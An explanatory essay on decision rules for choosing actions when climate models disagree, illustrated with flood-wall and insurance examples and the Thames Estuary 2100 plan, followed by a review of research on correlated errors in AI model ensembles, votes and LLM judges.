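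Roussos and colleagues call the doubled price unjustified and say that the insurer loses business by charging it. Their criticism is fair if the true probability lies within the range of the models. But doubling, though arbitrary, allows for an error that all the models share. If all ten omit some effect of warmer seas and the true probability is 1.5 percent, the insurer would lose an average of $590 a year on a contract priced at the high-confidence minimum, but only $60 on one priced by doubling.

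### Objections to the confidence approach

The approach can allow for shared error if people recognise it. Roussos and colleagues say that when an ensemble represents only part of the uncertainty, people should have low confidence even in the full range of its results. A high-stakes decision then needs a wider range, which in the extreme case runs from 0 to 100 percent. At a probability of 100 percent, the minimum price of the contract would be $105,000, which is more than it pays out, so the insurer could sell no contracts. To avoid this, someone has to decide how far the range should extend beyond the models' results, and the ensemble gives little guidance on that.

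The experts who make this decision may share the models' errors. They can lower their confidence for a fault they know about, as the modellers did with the model from another region, but not for one that nobody has noticed. If an insurer had used nested sets before anyone thought of the particles that may have cooled the Atlantic, the higher landfall rates of the active baseline models could have been missing at every level of confidence, however carefully the experts ranked the existing models.

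*The IPCC Uncertainty Framework*, a critique of the proposal by Bradley, Helgeson and Hill, questions whether experts can rank the sets by confidence. If the probabilities were estimates of an objective chance, confidence could be how strongly experts believe that a set contains the right one. But published distributions for climate sensitivity mostly express incomplete knowledge, not chance. If the probabilities are instead the experts' degrees of belief given all the evidence, every set rests on the same evidence, so the amount of evidence cannot justify more confidence in one set than in another. The critique argues that scientists should combine the evidence into one overall judgement, as the IPCC did in its 2021 assessment of climate sensitivity.

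In *Navigating confidence–precision trade-offs in assessment*, Bradley, Helgeson and Hill (2025) reply to a comment that recommended against their proposal. They defend giving up precision to gain confidence, and attribute the opposition to an overzealous Bayesianism that doesn't suit the IPCC. They add that they are not committed to any one procedure for judging confidence, and that the IPCC's Sixth Assessment Report used a version of the procedure in dispute.

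The hurricane case supports Bradley, Helgeson and Hill up to a point, because past storms and the modellers' knowledge gave the insurer some basis for ranking the models. A projection for the 2090s has no comparable record of forecasts, so the ranking would depend much more on expert opinion. Different teams may also mean different things by "high confidence". Bradley and colleagues acknowledge that the IPCC would need a common scale and call developing one a major challenge.

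An insurer can decide how much confidence it needs for a single contract, but climate policy affects people in many countries and generations, who may disagree about both the stakes and how cautious to be. Bradley, Helgeson and Hill regard these as questions of value, on which climate scientists have no special authority, and propose that policymakers tell the IPCC at the start which levels of confidence they need. At present, IPCC authors who could report either "likely" with medium confidence or "more likely than not" with high confidence usually choose one. If they report only the medium-confidence finding, that might be enough for a farmer choosing next year's crop, but an engineer designing a dam above a town might need the high-confidence one.

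## Choosing an action when models disagree

An engineer who has judged how much confidence a range of projections deserves still has to choose a design, and the best design may differ from one model to the next. The best-known decision rules for such cases compare actions by their expected cost, worst-case cost or largest regret. These rules can lead to different choices even when everyone accepts the same models, and adding a model to the ensemble affects them differently.

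### A flood wall under three models

Suppose a town can build a low, medium or high flood wall. Of three climate models, A projects the lowest sea level and C the highest, with B in between. The town's engineers estimate the combined cost of construction and later flood damage for each wall under each model, in millions of pounds.

| Wall | Model A | Model B | Model C | Average | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
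| Low | 10 | 50 | 130 | 63.3 | 130 |
| Medium | 30 | 30 | 90 | 50 | 90 |
| High | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 |

The expected cost of a wall is its cost under each model, multiplied by the probability of that model and added up:

expected cost = p_A × cost under A + p_B × cost under B + p_C × cost under C

If the town gives each model a probability of one third, each wall's expected cost is the average of its costs under the three models, and the medium wall has the lowest expected cost, at 50.

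The worst-case rule, developed by the statistician Abraham Wald, needs no probabilities. It is to choose the wall whose highest cost is lowest, which here is the high wall, because it never costs more than 70. The high wall costs seven times as much as the low one if model A is right, but this does not affect the choice.

Minimax regret also needs no probabilities, but it takes such waste into account. The regret of an action under a model is

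regret = cost of the action − cost of the cheapest action under the same model

The rule picks the action whose largest regret is smallest.

| Wall | Regret under A | Regret under B | Regret under C | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0 | 20 | 60 | 60 |
| Medium | 20 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| High | 60 | 40 | 0 | 60 |

The medium wall is never more than £20 million worse than the best choice, so it has the smallest largest regret.

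Now suppose a modelling centre submits five more versions of model A that give identical results. The low wall is then the best choice in six of the eight models, and its average cost falls to 30, below the medium wall's 37.5. The copies don't affect the other two rules, because each wall's highest cost and largest regret stay the same.

Next, someone adds model D, which projects much higher seas. Under D, the low, medium and high walls cost 250, 200 and 90. The medium wall's regret under D is 110, so the regret rule now picks the high wall, whose largest regret is still 60.

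| Models in the ensemble | Equal weights | Worst case | Minimax regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | Medium | High | Medium |
| A, B, C and five copies of A | Low | High | Medium |
| A, B, C, five copies of A, and D | Low | High | High |
| A, B, C, D | High | High | High |

The last row shows that an extreme model can also change an average, but its influence depends on its weight. If A, B and C share the remaining probability equally, the high wall has the lowest expected cost only if D has a probability above about 15 percent. Under the regret rule, D has its full influence as soon as the town includes it in the ensemble, even if everyone thinks it very unlikely. Anyone using averages has to decide how to count related models, whereas the regret rule requires deciding which extreme models are credible.

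### The ensemble as a set of credible models

Manski, Sanstad and DeCanio (2021), in *Addressing Partial Identification in Climate Modeling and Policy Analysis*, propose that climate policymakers use minimax regret instead of averaging models. They treat the choice between models as a problem of partial identification, a term from econometrics. A quantity is partially identified if the evidence and credible assumptions narrow it to a set of values, but no amount of additional data of the same kind would narrow it to one.

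A survey with missing answers is a simple example. If 80 percent of people reply and 60 percent of those say yes, 48 percent of the whole sample said yes. The 20 percent who didn't reply could all have said no or all have said yes, so the true share is between 48 and 68 percent, apart from sampling error. A larger survey with the same response rate would reduce the sampling error but not this range. Researchers can get a single figure by assuming that nonrespondents resemble respondents, but the result is only as credible as that assumption.

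Existing evidence cannot identify one best climate model, and using weights to combine the remaining models' projections into one requires an added assumption. Manski and colleagues would give the policymaker the whole set of projections. They see no need for a single projection, because minimax regret can produce a single decision without one.

They also question a common reason for averaging, which is that the average of many models often matches observations better than individual models do. If the real value is y, then for any set of models

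(x̄ − y)² = average of (xᵢ − y)² − average of (xᵢ − x̄)²

The squared error of the average can therefore never exceed the average squared error of the models. This holds even when every model has the same fault, so it proves little about whether the average is accurate. For example, the average of the five models that omit a feedback is wrong by 0.7 °C, a squared error of 0.49, while their individual squared errors average 0.57. The algebra doesn't explain cases in which the average is more accurate than even the best model, so those cases remain some evidence in favour of averaging.

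To show how their proposal works, Manski and colleagues applied it to six CMIP5 models. They reduced each model to one number, m, the warming it projects for every trillion tonnes of carbon emitted. The values ran from 1.57 °C for the American model GFDL to 2.44 °C for the Japanese model MIROC. The cost in each year was

cost = ½ × α × (emissions cut)² + ½ × β × (m × cumulative emissions)²

where α sets the cost of cutting emissions and β the damage from warming. Starting from a scenario with very high emissions, they found the path of cuts that minimised the total cost under each model, discounting future costs by 5 percent a year. They then calculated the regret of following each path if another model was right. The table gives their results for three of the six paths.

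| Path designed for | Regret if GFDL is right | Regret if FIO is right | Regret if MIROC is right | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GFDL | 0 | 0.0106 | 0.0656 | 0.0656 |
| FIO | 0.0094 | 0 | 0.0207 | 0.0207 |
| MIROC | 0.0491 | 0.0175 | 0 | 0.0491 |

The path designed for FIO, a Chinese model with an intermediate m of 1.94 °C, has the lowest maximum regret of the six paths. The working paper gives this minimax regret as 0.0175, but that is the regret of following MIROC's path if FIO is right. The figure should be 0.0207 by the paper's definition.

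The lowest possible total cost was 0.293 if GFDL was right and 0.554 if MIROC was right. The FIO path would cost at most about 4 percent more than the best path, whichever of the six models was right. The worst-case rule selects the MIROC path, which would cost about 17 percent more than necessary if GFDL was right. In the paper, FIO was also selected for all nine combinations of α and β tested.

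The exercise is an illustration, not a recommended climate policy. It assumes that one of the six models is right, and the authors point out that no finite ensemble can cover "unknown unknowns".

*Minimax-Regret Climate Policy with Deep Uncertainty in Climate Modeling and Intergenerational Discounting* (2022), by the same economists, extends the method by varying the discount rate as well as the climate model. A low rate favours fast, deep emissions cuts because it gives more weight to damage in the distant future. People disagree about the rate partly on ethical grounds, so better climate models would not settle the question.

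Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined*, makes the general case that decision-makers need not accept one theory when the evidence fits several. Those who don't can claim only that their policy is reasonable by a stated rule, not that it is optimal. Manski thinks this is better than claiming optimality based on an arbitrary choice of theory.

In a second paper from the same year, *Credible Discourse on Climate Policy*, he describes the 2021 proposal as abandoning multi-model ensemble analysis. He is rejecting the combination of models into one forecast, since his own method still needs several models. He also criticises public reports that compare policies only in words. His examples from 2025 are a US Department of Energy report, which warned that aggressive emission cuts could do more harm than good, and a National Academies report, which found that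 emissions endanger Americans' health and welfare. The Academies' committee had to answer only whether emissions were dangerous, so it did not need to compare policies. But none of the three rules can choose a policy without estimates of both the damage from warming and the cost of preventing it.

### Which options and which extremes to include

Adding an option can change which action the regret rule selects, even when the rule rejects the new option. In the example with models A, B and C, an engineer might propose a tidal barrier that would cost the town 150 under A or B but only 10 under C, because the national government would pay for most of it if the seas rose that far. The barrier's largest regret is 140, so the rule rejects it. But it lowers the best available cost under C from 70 to 10, which raises the medium wall's regret there from 20 to 80. The high wall's regret under C rises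 only to 60, so under the rule the town should now build the high wall instead of the medium one.

Many people find this irrational, because the barrier doesn't change what the walls cost. A defender of the rule can reply that regret measures how far an action falls short of what was achievable, and that the barrier makes more achievable. That reply is consistent, but it means a person who controls the list of options can influence the result without changing any cost estimate. Expected cost and worst-case cost don't have this problem, because each wall is scored separately.

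The climate policy result also depends on the list of options. Manski and colleagues compared only the six paths that were best under one of the models, and they acknowledge that another path might do better. Because the costs in their model are quadratic, it follows from their numbers that a blend of about three quarters FIO's path and one quarter that of the British model HadGEM2 would lower the largest regret from 0.0207 to about 0.016 or less.

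Mixing options can help whenever people can divide their resources. Suppose a budget would prevent £4–7 million of damage if a town spent it on pumps, and £3–9 million if it restored salt marshes instead, and any combination of these values is possible. The worst-case rule picks pumps, because 4 is more than 3. If the town can choose only one, the regret rule picks marshes, because pumps could fall short by 9 − 4 = 5 and marshes by only 7 − 3 = 4. If the benefits are proportional to spending, a formula that Manski gives puts the share for marshes at

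5 / (5 + 4) = 56 percent

which reduces the largest regret from £4 million to £2.2 million. But a town can't build 56 percent of a flood wall and expect it to work.

A more serious objection is that implausible extremes influence both the regret rule and the worst-case rule. A hot CMIP6 model that would barely affect a weighted average could determine the policy under minimax regret. Using the whole non-discountable envelope makes this worse because it keeps such models in the set. The confidence approach limits the set according to the stakes, but someone still has to decide which models to include.

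Ghirri, Marinacci and colleagues (2026), in *Decision-making under model misspecification*, use a rule that replaces this boundary with a gradual penalty. It also allows for the possibility that none of the models is right. The rule scores an action by the lowest value, over every probability distribution p, of

expected utility under p + (1/λ) × distance from p to the nearest credible model

The decision-maker then picks the action with the highest score. Distributions far from current knowledge incur a large penalty, so they affect the score less. The number λ measures how much the decision-maker fears that all the models are wrong. As λ approaches zero, only the credible models affect the score.

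Suppose the only credible model gives a 1 percent chance of a flood costing £100 million, so the expected cost is £1 million. If λ is 0.01 for costs in millions of pounds, the rule makes the risk equivalent to a guaranteed loss of £1.7 million. If λ is 0.05, the equivalent loss is £18 million. Ghirri and colleagues describe λ as a matter of taste, and climate data cannot determine it.

They applied the rule to ten combinations of economic models and damage estimates, and to limits on total carbon dioxide emissions from 750 to 2,000 billion tonnes. Decision-makers who allowed for error in all the models chose stricter limits and less temporary overshoot. This supports caution, but the result depends on which outcomes the models include. Their measure of distance is infinite for any distribution that gives some probability to an outcome that has zero probability in every model. The rule can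 therefore give more weight to a neglected risk, but it can't add a risk that every model rules out.

### Searching for the conditions under which a plan fails

Smith, Palmer and colleagues (2014), in *Changing How Earth System Modeling Is Done to Provide More Useful Information*, contrast two ways of using projections. In the first, which they call "predict then act", people wait until scientists are confident about what will happen. In the second, people treat projections as examples of what might happen and look for actions that would work reasonably well in many of them. Robust decision making, developed by Robert Lempert and colleagues at the American research institute RAND, is a systematic way of doing the second.

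Analysts start with a plan instead of a forecast. They simulate how the plan performs in hundreds or thousands of possible futures, mark the futures in which it misses its goals, and search for a simple description of the conditions those futures share. They then revise the plan to deal with these conditions and test it again. Decision-makers see how much each revision costs and which failures it prevents.

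Suppose analysts test the medium flood wall in 1,000 futures that vary in sea level, storm strength and population, and it fails in 200. The wall fails in 180 of the 225 futures in which the sea rises by more than 0.8 m, or 80 percent of them, and these failures make up 90 percent of the total. The town should therefore investigate whether the sea could rise by more than 0.8 m. The analysts did not estimate how likely each future is, so the 200 failures don't mean that the wall has a 20 percent chance of failing.

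*Computational Intelligence for Studying Sustainability Challenges* applies methods of this kind to climate policy. It compares nine policy regimes in 600 cases, which combine different values for climate sensitivity, the discount rate, how much carbon natural sinks absorb and how easily clean energy can replace fossil fuels. A policy succeeds if it stabilises emissions and keeps warming to 2 °C by the end of the century. The best policy depended most on climate sensitivity and the ease of replacing fossil fuels. It was stronger when sensitivity was high and weaker when replacement was easy.

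This approach helps when models share an error. Analysts can test the wall against a rise of 1.2 m even if no climate model projects one, and the wall's limit of 0.8 m is the same whichever process raises the sea. Analysts still have to decide how far to extend the test, and they can miss a failure that depends on something they never varied. To decide whether preventing a failure is worth the money, the town also has to judge how seriously to take a rise of more than 0.8 m.

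### The Thames Estuary 2100 plan

Deciding whether D can be ruled out is less urgent if the plan can change later. Suppose the town can build a medium wall on stronger foundations and raise it if the sea rises quickly. The total cost would be £33 million under A or B, £75 million under C and £95 million under D. With all four models in the ensemble, this plan's largest regret is £23 million, compared with £60 million for the high wall, so allowing for D no longer requires the town to spend £70 million immediately. If the town is sure that D is wrong, the ordinary medium wall is still slightly better, with a largest regret of £20 million.

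London's flood defences follow this principle. The Thames Barrier has protected the city from tidal floods since 1982, and in 2012 the Environment Agency published Thames Estuary 2100, a plan for the rest of the century. The agency planned for sea level to rise by about 0.9 m by 2100, but also considered a high-end scenario, H++, in which higher seas and stronger storm surges raise extreme water levels by 2.7 m. Planners had earlier used 4.2 m, but reduced it because of Met Office research.

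The planners used H++, which had no probability attached, to check that early work would keep stronger defences feasible. They did not propose to build for it straight away. The sequence begins with maintaining and raising existing walls and protecting land that later defences may need. Later options include improving the present barrier, building a new one downstream and, for the largest sea-level rises, building a barrage with locks across the river.

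The Agency monitors ten indicators to decide when to act, including sea level, peak surges, the condition of the defences and how often the barrier closes. Because a major defence takes decades to plan and build, the decision has to come well before the old one becomes inadequate:

rise that triggers a decision = rise the defences can withstand − expected yearly rise × years needed to replace them

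For example, if sea defences can withstand a rise of 0.9 m and take 30 years to replace, and the sea is expected to rise by 10 mm a year, planners need to decide on replacement by the time the sea has risen 0.6 m. If the expected rate is 20 mm a year, they need to decide by 0.3 m. Faster rise lowers the level that triggers the decision, and the sea reaches that level sooner. The ensemble's spread helps planners choose a cautious rate, and measurements then show whether they need to change it.

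After its ten-year review, the Agency published an updated plan in 2023 that brought forward the deadline for raising defences upstream of the barrier from 2065 to 2050. The plan also set 2040 as the deadline for deciding how to improve or replace the barrier, so that the new arrangement can be working by 2070.

This method depends on getting enough warning. If Antarctic ice began to collapse quickly and the sea rose by the remaining margin in 15 years, a 30-year building programme would finish too late. Waiting is also risky if a future government ignores a trigger or allows housing on the land that a new barrier needs.

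### When the spread matters

Spread matters to a decision if the best action changes somewhere within it. Suppose raising a sea wall costs £20 million and prevents £50 million of damage for every metre the sea rises. The work is worthwhile if the sea rises by more than 0.4 m. If the models project 0.6 to 1.0 m, raising the wall is worthwhile across the whole range, and it still would be if the range were 0.6 to 3.0 m. If they project 0.35 to 0.45 m, the spread is only 0.1 m, but raising the wall is worthwhile under some projections and not others.

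When one action has the lowest cost under every model, it also has the lowest average cost however the models are weighted, the lowest worst-case cost and no regret. All three rules therefore select it, and decision-makers can act without first settling how to count related models.

In the flood-wall table, the best wall has an expected cost of £50 million when models A, B and C are weighted equally. If the town could first learn which model was right, it would pay £10 million, £30 million or £70 million, an average of £36.7 million. It should therefore spend up to £13.3 million on finding out, provided the research could settle the question before the wall has to be built. If the same wall had the lowest cost under every model, the research would be worth nothing to the decision, however much the projections differed.

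Even when all the models lead to the same decision, they can share an error, so it is worth calculating how large that error would have to be to reverse the decision. With projections of 0.6 to 1.0 m of sea-level rise, raising the wall is a mistake only if even the lowest projection is at least 0.2 m too high. The town can compare that margin with past errors in such projections and with the possible effects of processes the models leave out.

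Manski and colleagues' calculations supported fairly aggressive emissions cuts under all six climate models they used, with the largest cuts under the warmest model. The choice of climate model therefore affected how much to cut but not whether to cut. However, every calculation used the same discount rate and the same form of damage function, so the agreement across climate models does not test those economic assumptions.

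## What agreement among AI models shows

People who build and use AI also run several models on the same problem and take agreement as a sign that the answer is right. As with climate models, the agreement may come from a shared mistake. Shared mistakes are easier to investigate in AI models because many of the problems have known answers, so researchers can count how often the models are wrong together.

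### Deep ensembles

A neural network is a program with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training changes the weights until the network's outputs fit a set of examples. It starts from random weights and goes through the examples in random order, so repeating it gives a slightly different network. A deep ensemble is a group of networks made by repeating the training in this way. If they disagree about a new case, researchers infer that the training examples did not determine the answer.

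Lakshminarayanan and others proposed the method in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (2016). When the networks predict a number, each network m gives a mean μ_m and a variance σ_m², and the combined prediction has

total variance = average of the σ_m² + variance of the μ_m

The first term estimates randomness in the data, such as measurement noise. The second is the disagreement between the networks.

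All the networks have the same training data, architecture (the arrangement of their parts) and objective (the formula that scores their outputs during training), so the ensemble samples only the randomness of training. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) compared the effect of this randomness with that of drawing a different training sample, and found that the randomness seemed to account for most of the uncertainty. That is encouraging, but the comparison does not cover faults that all the networks share because of their data or architecture.

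Suppose the correct output for some input is 5, with a noise variance of 0.01, but the training method favours smooth curves and every network predicts 4. Their disagreement is then almost zero. Training also adjusts each network's σ² to match its squared errors, which average 1² + 0.01 = 1.01. A reader would wrongly conclude from these two terms that the data are noisy and the model is well determined. *Position* (2025), a paper on the limits of such methods, found this pattern in a deep ensemble trained on artificial data.

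According to the review *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), benchmarks published in 2019 and 2020 made deep ensembles the standard method, although their advantage shrinks if researchers first calibrate the individual networks. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes models that do equally well on test data but behave differently in use. Test data usually come from the same source as the training data, so equal scores show only that the models handle that kind of data equally well. Deep ensembles are useful partly because disagreement among their networks can reveal that new data differ from the training data, but networks that have all learned the same misleading pattern will continue to agree.

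### When the data change

Recent experiments show that this warning is useful but limited. *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (2026) tested how well a deep ensemble sorted small photographs into ten categories. On ordinary images, the ensemble was right 95.2 percent of the time, and its confidence differed from its accuracy by less than 1 percentage point on average. On heavily corrupted images, its accuracy fell to 57.5 percent and the gap rose to about 21 points. It still did better than a single network and two methods that need less computation.

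*Reliability analysis for BraTS-GoAT segmentation* (2026) used three networks to outline tumours in 271 brain scans. Severe blurring increased disagreement among the networks by about 31 percent but barely changed the confidence of a single network. Disagreement was therefore the better sign that something was wrong with a scan, but it became less useful for locating errors within the scan as the damage got worse.

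McAfee and Barnes (2025), in *Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?*, studied a change more like the one climate scientists face. They trained 100 networks on a climate model's output for 1850–1949 to predict El Niño, the periodic warming of the tropical Pacific, up to 24 months ahead. When they applied the networks to the same model's simulation of a warmer future, the networks' errors and disagreement grew, and their estimates of randomness in the climate became less reliable.

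The combined prediction's advantage over a typical single network also grew as the networks disagreed more. This follows from the same algebra that makes the average of several climate models at least as accurate as a typical model. However, all the training and test data came from one climate model, so disagreement could show that the simulated Pacific had changed, but not that the model simulated it incorrectly.

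Disagreement among models is calculated without directly comparing a new case with the training data. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026) points out that someone therefore has to test whether disagreement increases on unfamiliar cases.

### Machine-learned weather forecasts

Some weather models are now neural networks that learn from past weather instead of solving physical equations. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) compared two of them, WeatherGen and WeatherNext2, with ECMWF's ensemble, using temperatures over land in 2022. Both networks produce a range of plausible forecasts, so their developers can train them to have a suitable spread, whereas the spread of an ordinary deep ensemble is only a by-product of training.

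For forecasts three days ahead, WeatherNext2 scored 25 percent better than ECMWF's ensemble and WeatherGen scored 17 percent better, on a measure that rewards both accuracy and a suitable spread. Statistical correction improved ECMWF's score by 14 percent. ECMWF's uncorrected spread was only about two thirds of its error in the first days, although it matches the error much better for pressure patterns higher in the atmosphere. Both AI ensembles had a spread close to their error.

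Wessel and colleagues also examined record heat, meaning temperatures above the 1979–2017 maximum for that place, month and time of day.

| Ensemble | Records observed ÷ records forecast, three days ahead | Share of records above every member |
|---|---|---|
| ECMWF | 1.48 | 39–45% |
| ECMWF, corrected | 0.72 | 9–16% |
| WeatherGen | about 0.95 | 11–21% |
| WeatherNext2 | 0.97 | 9–17% |

Records occurred 48 percent more often than ECMWF's probabilities implied, but about as often as the AI ensembles' probabilities implied. The last column is harder to interpret because it counts only cases in which a record occurred. Those cases are more likely to be surprises, so even a perfectly reliable ensemble would miss a larger share of them than of all cases.

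Earlier in 2026, Zhang and others found that physical models forecast record-breaking weather better than neural networks did. Wessel and colleagues attribute this to the type of forecast tested. The networks gave a single forecast and were trained to minimise squared error, which favours predicting the average of the possible outcomes. If there is a 30 percent chance of 40 °C and a 70 percent chance of 34 °C, such a network should predict 35.8 °C. A single run of a physical model might reach 40 °C, so the physical model looks better if researchers examine only the days when 40 °C occurred.

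These results cover one year and one variable. The conformal prediction study described earlier found that machine-learned weather ensembles usually covered too few outcomes, so good calibration for land temperature may not extend to other variables. A forecast for the next few days also starts from the observed atmosphere, which contains much of the information about a coming heatwave, while a projection for the 2090s has no comparable information to start from.

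### Emulators in an unfamiliar climate

Researchers also train networks to imitate a climate model or one of its parts. In *No Epoch Like the Present*, Stanley-Clamp, Christensen and colleagues (2026) tested networks that replace the formulas for clouds and other processes smaller than a grid cell. They used the change between seasons as a substitute for observations of a much warmer climate, which do not exist.

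To check that this was reasonable, they trained up to 200 small networks per region to predict monthly rainfall. In three of four regions, the networks that performed better under a change of season also performed better under the change in climate from 1979–1988 to 2019–2025.

In the main experiment, they trained seven kinds of network on one season of a ten-year simulation and tested them on the others. Some seasons are harder to predict, so they measured

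relative error = error of a network trained on another season / error of a network trained on the test season

Across 336 trained networks, the relative error generally increased with the statistical distance between the seasons, for every region and type of network. A simple physical formula for radiation, with only 38 adjustable numbers, generalized best to new seasons but was the least accurate on the season used to fit it. Networks that treated clear and cloudy skies separately were a compromise between the two.

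The experiment measured the networks' error but not their disagreement, so we can't tell from it whether an ensemble would have given a warning. But every network design got worse when the climate changed, so using several designs does not by itself protect against such a change.

Schmidt, Benson and colleagues (2026), in *How Can Machine Learning Emulators Best Support Climate Science?*, add that an emulator reproduces the biases of the model it imitates. A network trained on the five imaginary models that omit a feedback could quickly produce a million simulations, all without the feedback. The spread of an emulator's results can represent the emulator's uncertainty, but researchers usually have to separately assess the choice of training data and the effects of a changing climate.

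### How often language models make the same mistake

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, learn from huge collections of text. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question when both are wrong, using answers from two public leaderboards, Helm and HuggingFace.

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random choice |
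|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| HuggingFace | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Random choice is a low baseline, because a tempting wrong option would attract even people who had never met. But some pairs of models were surprisingly similar. When a Google model and one from the company Writer were both wrong, they gave the same answer more than 99 percent of the time, though Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them.

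More accurate models made more similar errors. According to the study's regression for Helm, two models of average accuracy give the same wrong answer on about 60 percent of the questions they both get wrong, and two models that are each one standard deviation more accurate do so on about 74 percent. Coming from the same company adds only about 2 percentage points.

Kim and colleagues don't establish why models make the same errors. They cite research suggesting that different models come to represent information in similar ways. Another possibility is that strong models get the easy questions right, so their remaining errors are mostly on questions with a tempting wrong option or a mistake in the answer key. If the key is wrong, the models may be agreeing on the right answer.

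### A vote on Colombian law

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions. A majority vote answered 84.3 percent correctly, but the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered 90.5 percent correctly. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average.

The vote beat 11 of the 15 models and was about 10 points more accurate than their average, so Manrique and colleagues' conclusion that voting does not help is too strong. Someone who didn't know which model was best would have done better to trust the vote than to pick a model at random. But anyone who had tested the models on questions with known answers could have picked the best one and used it instead of the vote.

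They also report that at least one model was right on 98.4 percent of the questions, and infer that the group knows the answer even when the vote is wrong. The figure is weak evidence for that. Each question had four options, so 15 people guessing independently would include at least one correct answer

1 − 0.75¹⁵ = 98.7 percent

of the time.

### Asking one model many times

Evaluators can also ask one model the same question repeatedly and combine the answers. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (Fortuna and Bertalanič, 2026) tested this on 529 Fermi problems, which ask for rough estimates of quantities that are hard to look up, such as how much coffee people drank at a conference. Fortuna and Bertalanič collected 2.5 million answers from 15 models and measured errors in powers of ten, so an answer ten times too high has an error of 1.

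They split each answer's error into a part shared by all the model's answers to that question and a part specific to that answer. As with climate models, averaging reduces only the second part.

For any one question, the individual parts of the errors were almost uncorrelated, as the argument for averaging requires. But the shared part made up about 91 percent of the error variance for the median model. Combining 30 answers therefore reduced the typical error by a median of only 1.7 percent, and by no more than 5.4 percent for any model. By the effective number discussed earlier, the 30 answers were equivalent to about 1.1 independent ones.

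Different models also tended to be wrong on the same questions and in the same direction. The errors in single answers from two different models had a correlation of 0.59. This figure alone does not prove that the models share many mistakes, because a correlation of 0.5 would arise even if the truth behaved like another model's answer. More direct evidence is that all 15 models overestimated small quantities and underestimated large ones, and that their errors remained correlated after Fortuna and Bertalanič removed this pattern. Mistakes in the answer key explained little of the similarity.

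Discussion brought the models' answers closer together without improving them much. In teams of five copies of one model, three rounds of discussion reduced the spread of answers by 93 percent but left the shared error almost unchanged. When models revised their answers alone, they improved about as much as they did through discussion, but their answers moved further apart. A software fault showed some models incorrect versions of their teammates' answers, but excluding the affected cases did not change the results for these teams much.

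The models were fairly small and ran without extended reasoning, so the exact figures may not apply to the most capable systems. The experiment still gives a clear reason not to treat agreement that models reach after a discussion as independent confirmation.

### Models as judges

Many evaluators use one language model as a judge to mark another's answers. A judge without an answer key may mark an answer correct when it matches the judge's own. Suppose a judge is right on 80 of 100 questions and marks two models, one weaker than itself and one stronger.

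| | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 60 | 75 |
| Only the judge right | 20 | 5 |
| Only the model right | 5 | 15 |
| Both wrong, same answer | 9 | 3 |
| Both wrong, different answers | 6 | 2 |
| True score | 65 | 90 |
| Score from the judge | 69 | 78 |

The judge marks another model's answer as correct when both make the same mistake, and as wrong when only the other model is right. Kim and colleagues found this pattern in real data, where judges overstated the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from the judge's own company, and understated the accuracy of stronger ones.

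Adding more AI judges reduces the effect of errors that only one of them makes. It doesn't help when all the judges share the mistake of the model they are judging, because they will all approve it. Disagreement can be more informative than agreement. If two judges give different answers to a question with one right answer, at least one of them must be wrong, whereas two matching answers may both be wrong.

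A better remedy is to give the judges information from outside the panel. Manrique and colleagues had two judge models compare each written answer on Colombian law with an expert's answer. Human experts who didn't know which model had written an answer ranked the models in much the same order. This supports the ranking, although judges could rank models correctly and still score them all too high. Kim and colleagues recommend using questions with known answers to measure the judge's error separately for each model it grades.

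Shared judgements can also harm people outside the evaluation. In a simulated job market, Kim and colleagues had 20 firms each interview the top quarter of applicants. About 20 percent of applicants received no interview when each firm used a randomly chosen language model, compared with about 0.3 percent if the firms had picked applicants at random. Some of the models' agreement was justified, because some applicants suited the job better than others, but applying to more firms gave the rejected applicants much less protection than they might expect.

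### When voting helps

Whether repeated voting works depends on how a model's wrong answers are distributed. If a model gives the right answer 40 percent of the time, a large vote will almost always be right when no wrong answer appears more than 20 percent of the time, but almost always wrong when one wrong answer appears 50 percent of the time.

Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks*, found that 13 small models mostly gained little from such votes. On school mathematics problems, a single answer was right 34 percent of the time, and at least one of 30 answers was right 54 percent of the time. Voting captured almost none of that difference. If someone can check the answers, as when a computer program must pass a set of tests, extra attempts are valuable because only one has to be correct.

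Averaging also helps when most of the error is random. Fortuna and Bertalanič's study of Fermi problems included 15 questions about the number of objects in a container. One model's error fell by 22 percent when they combined 30 of its answers, though 15 questions are too few to support a general conclusion.

Combining different models can help more than combining copies of one. On the main set of Fermi problems, a mixture of five models of similar accuracy had 6.6 percent less error than teams of copies of each model. But none of the 4,928 mixtures did significantly better than a team of copies of the most accurate model. By contrast, the combined forecast of COVID-19 deaths described earlier outperformed every contributing model.

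An evaluator can also take shared errors into account when choosing the panel. Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, show that picking the most accurate models is best if their errors are independent, but that a less accurate model may add more information if the errors are correlated. In one of their examples, four models from different companies, with an average accuracy of 72 percent, answered a medical question correctly by three votes to one, while three GPT models with an average accuracy of 81 percent got it wrong by two votes to one.

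Turkmen and colleagues also calculate how far a panel can improve if all its models are equally accurate and equally correlated. In their calculation, a model is wrong when a hidden, Normally distributed score falls below a threshold, and ρ is the correlation between the scores of any two models. With an unlimited number of models, the error rate approaches

Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − accuracy) / √ρ)

where Φ(z) is the chance that a standard Normal variable is below z. If each model is right 80 percent of the time and ρ is 0.5, the panel will still be wrong about 12 percent of the time. If ρ is 0.8, it will be wrong about 17 percent of the time, hardly better than a single model.

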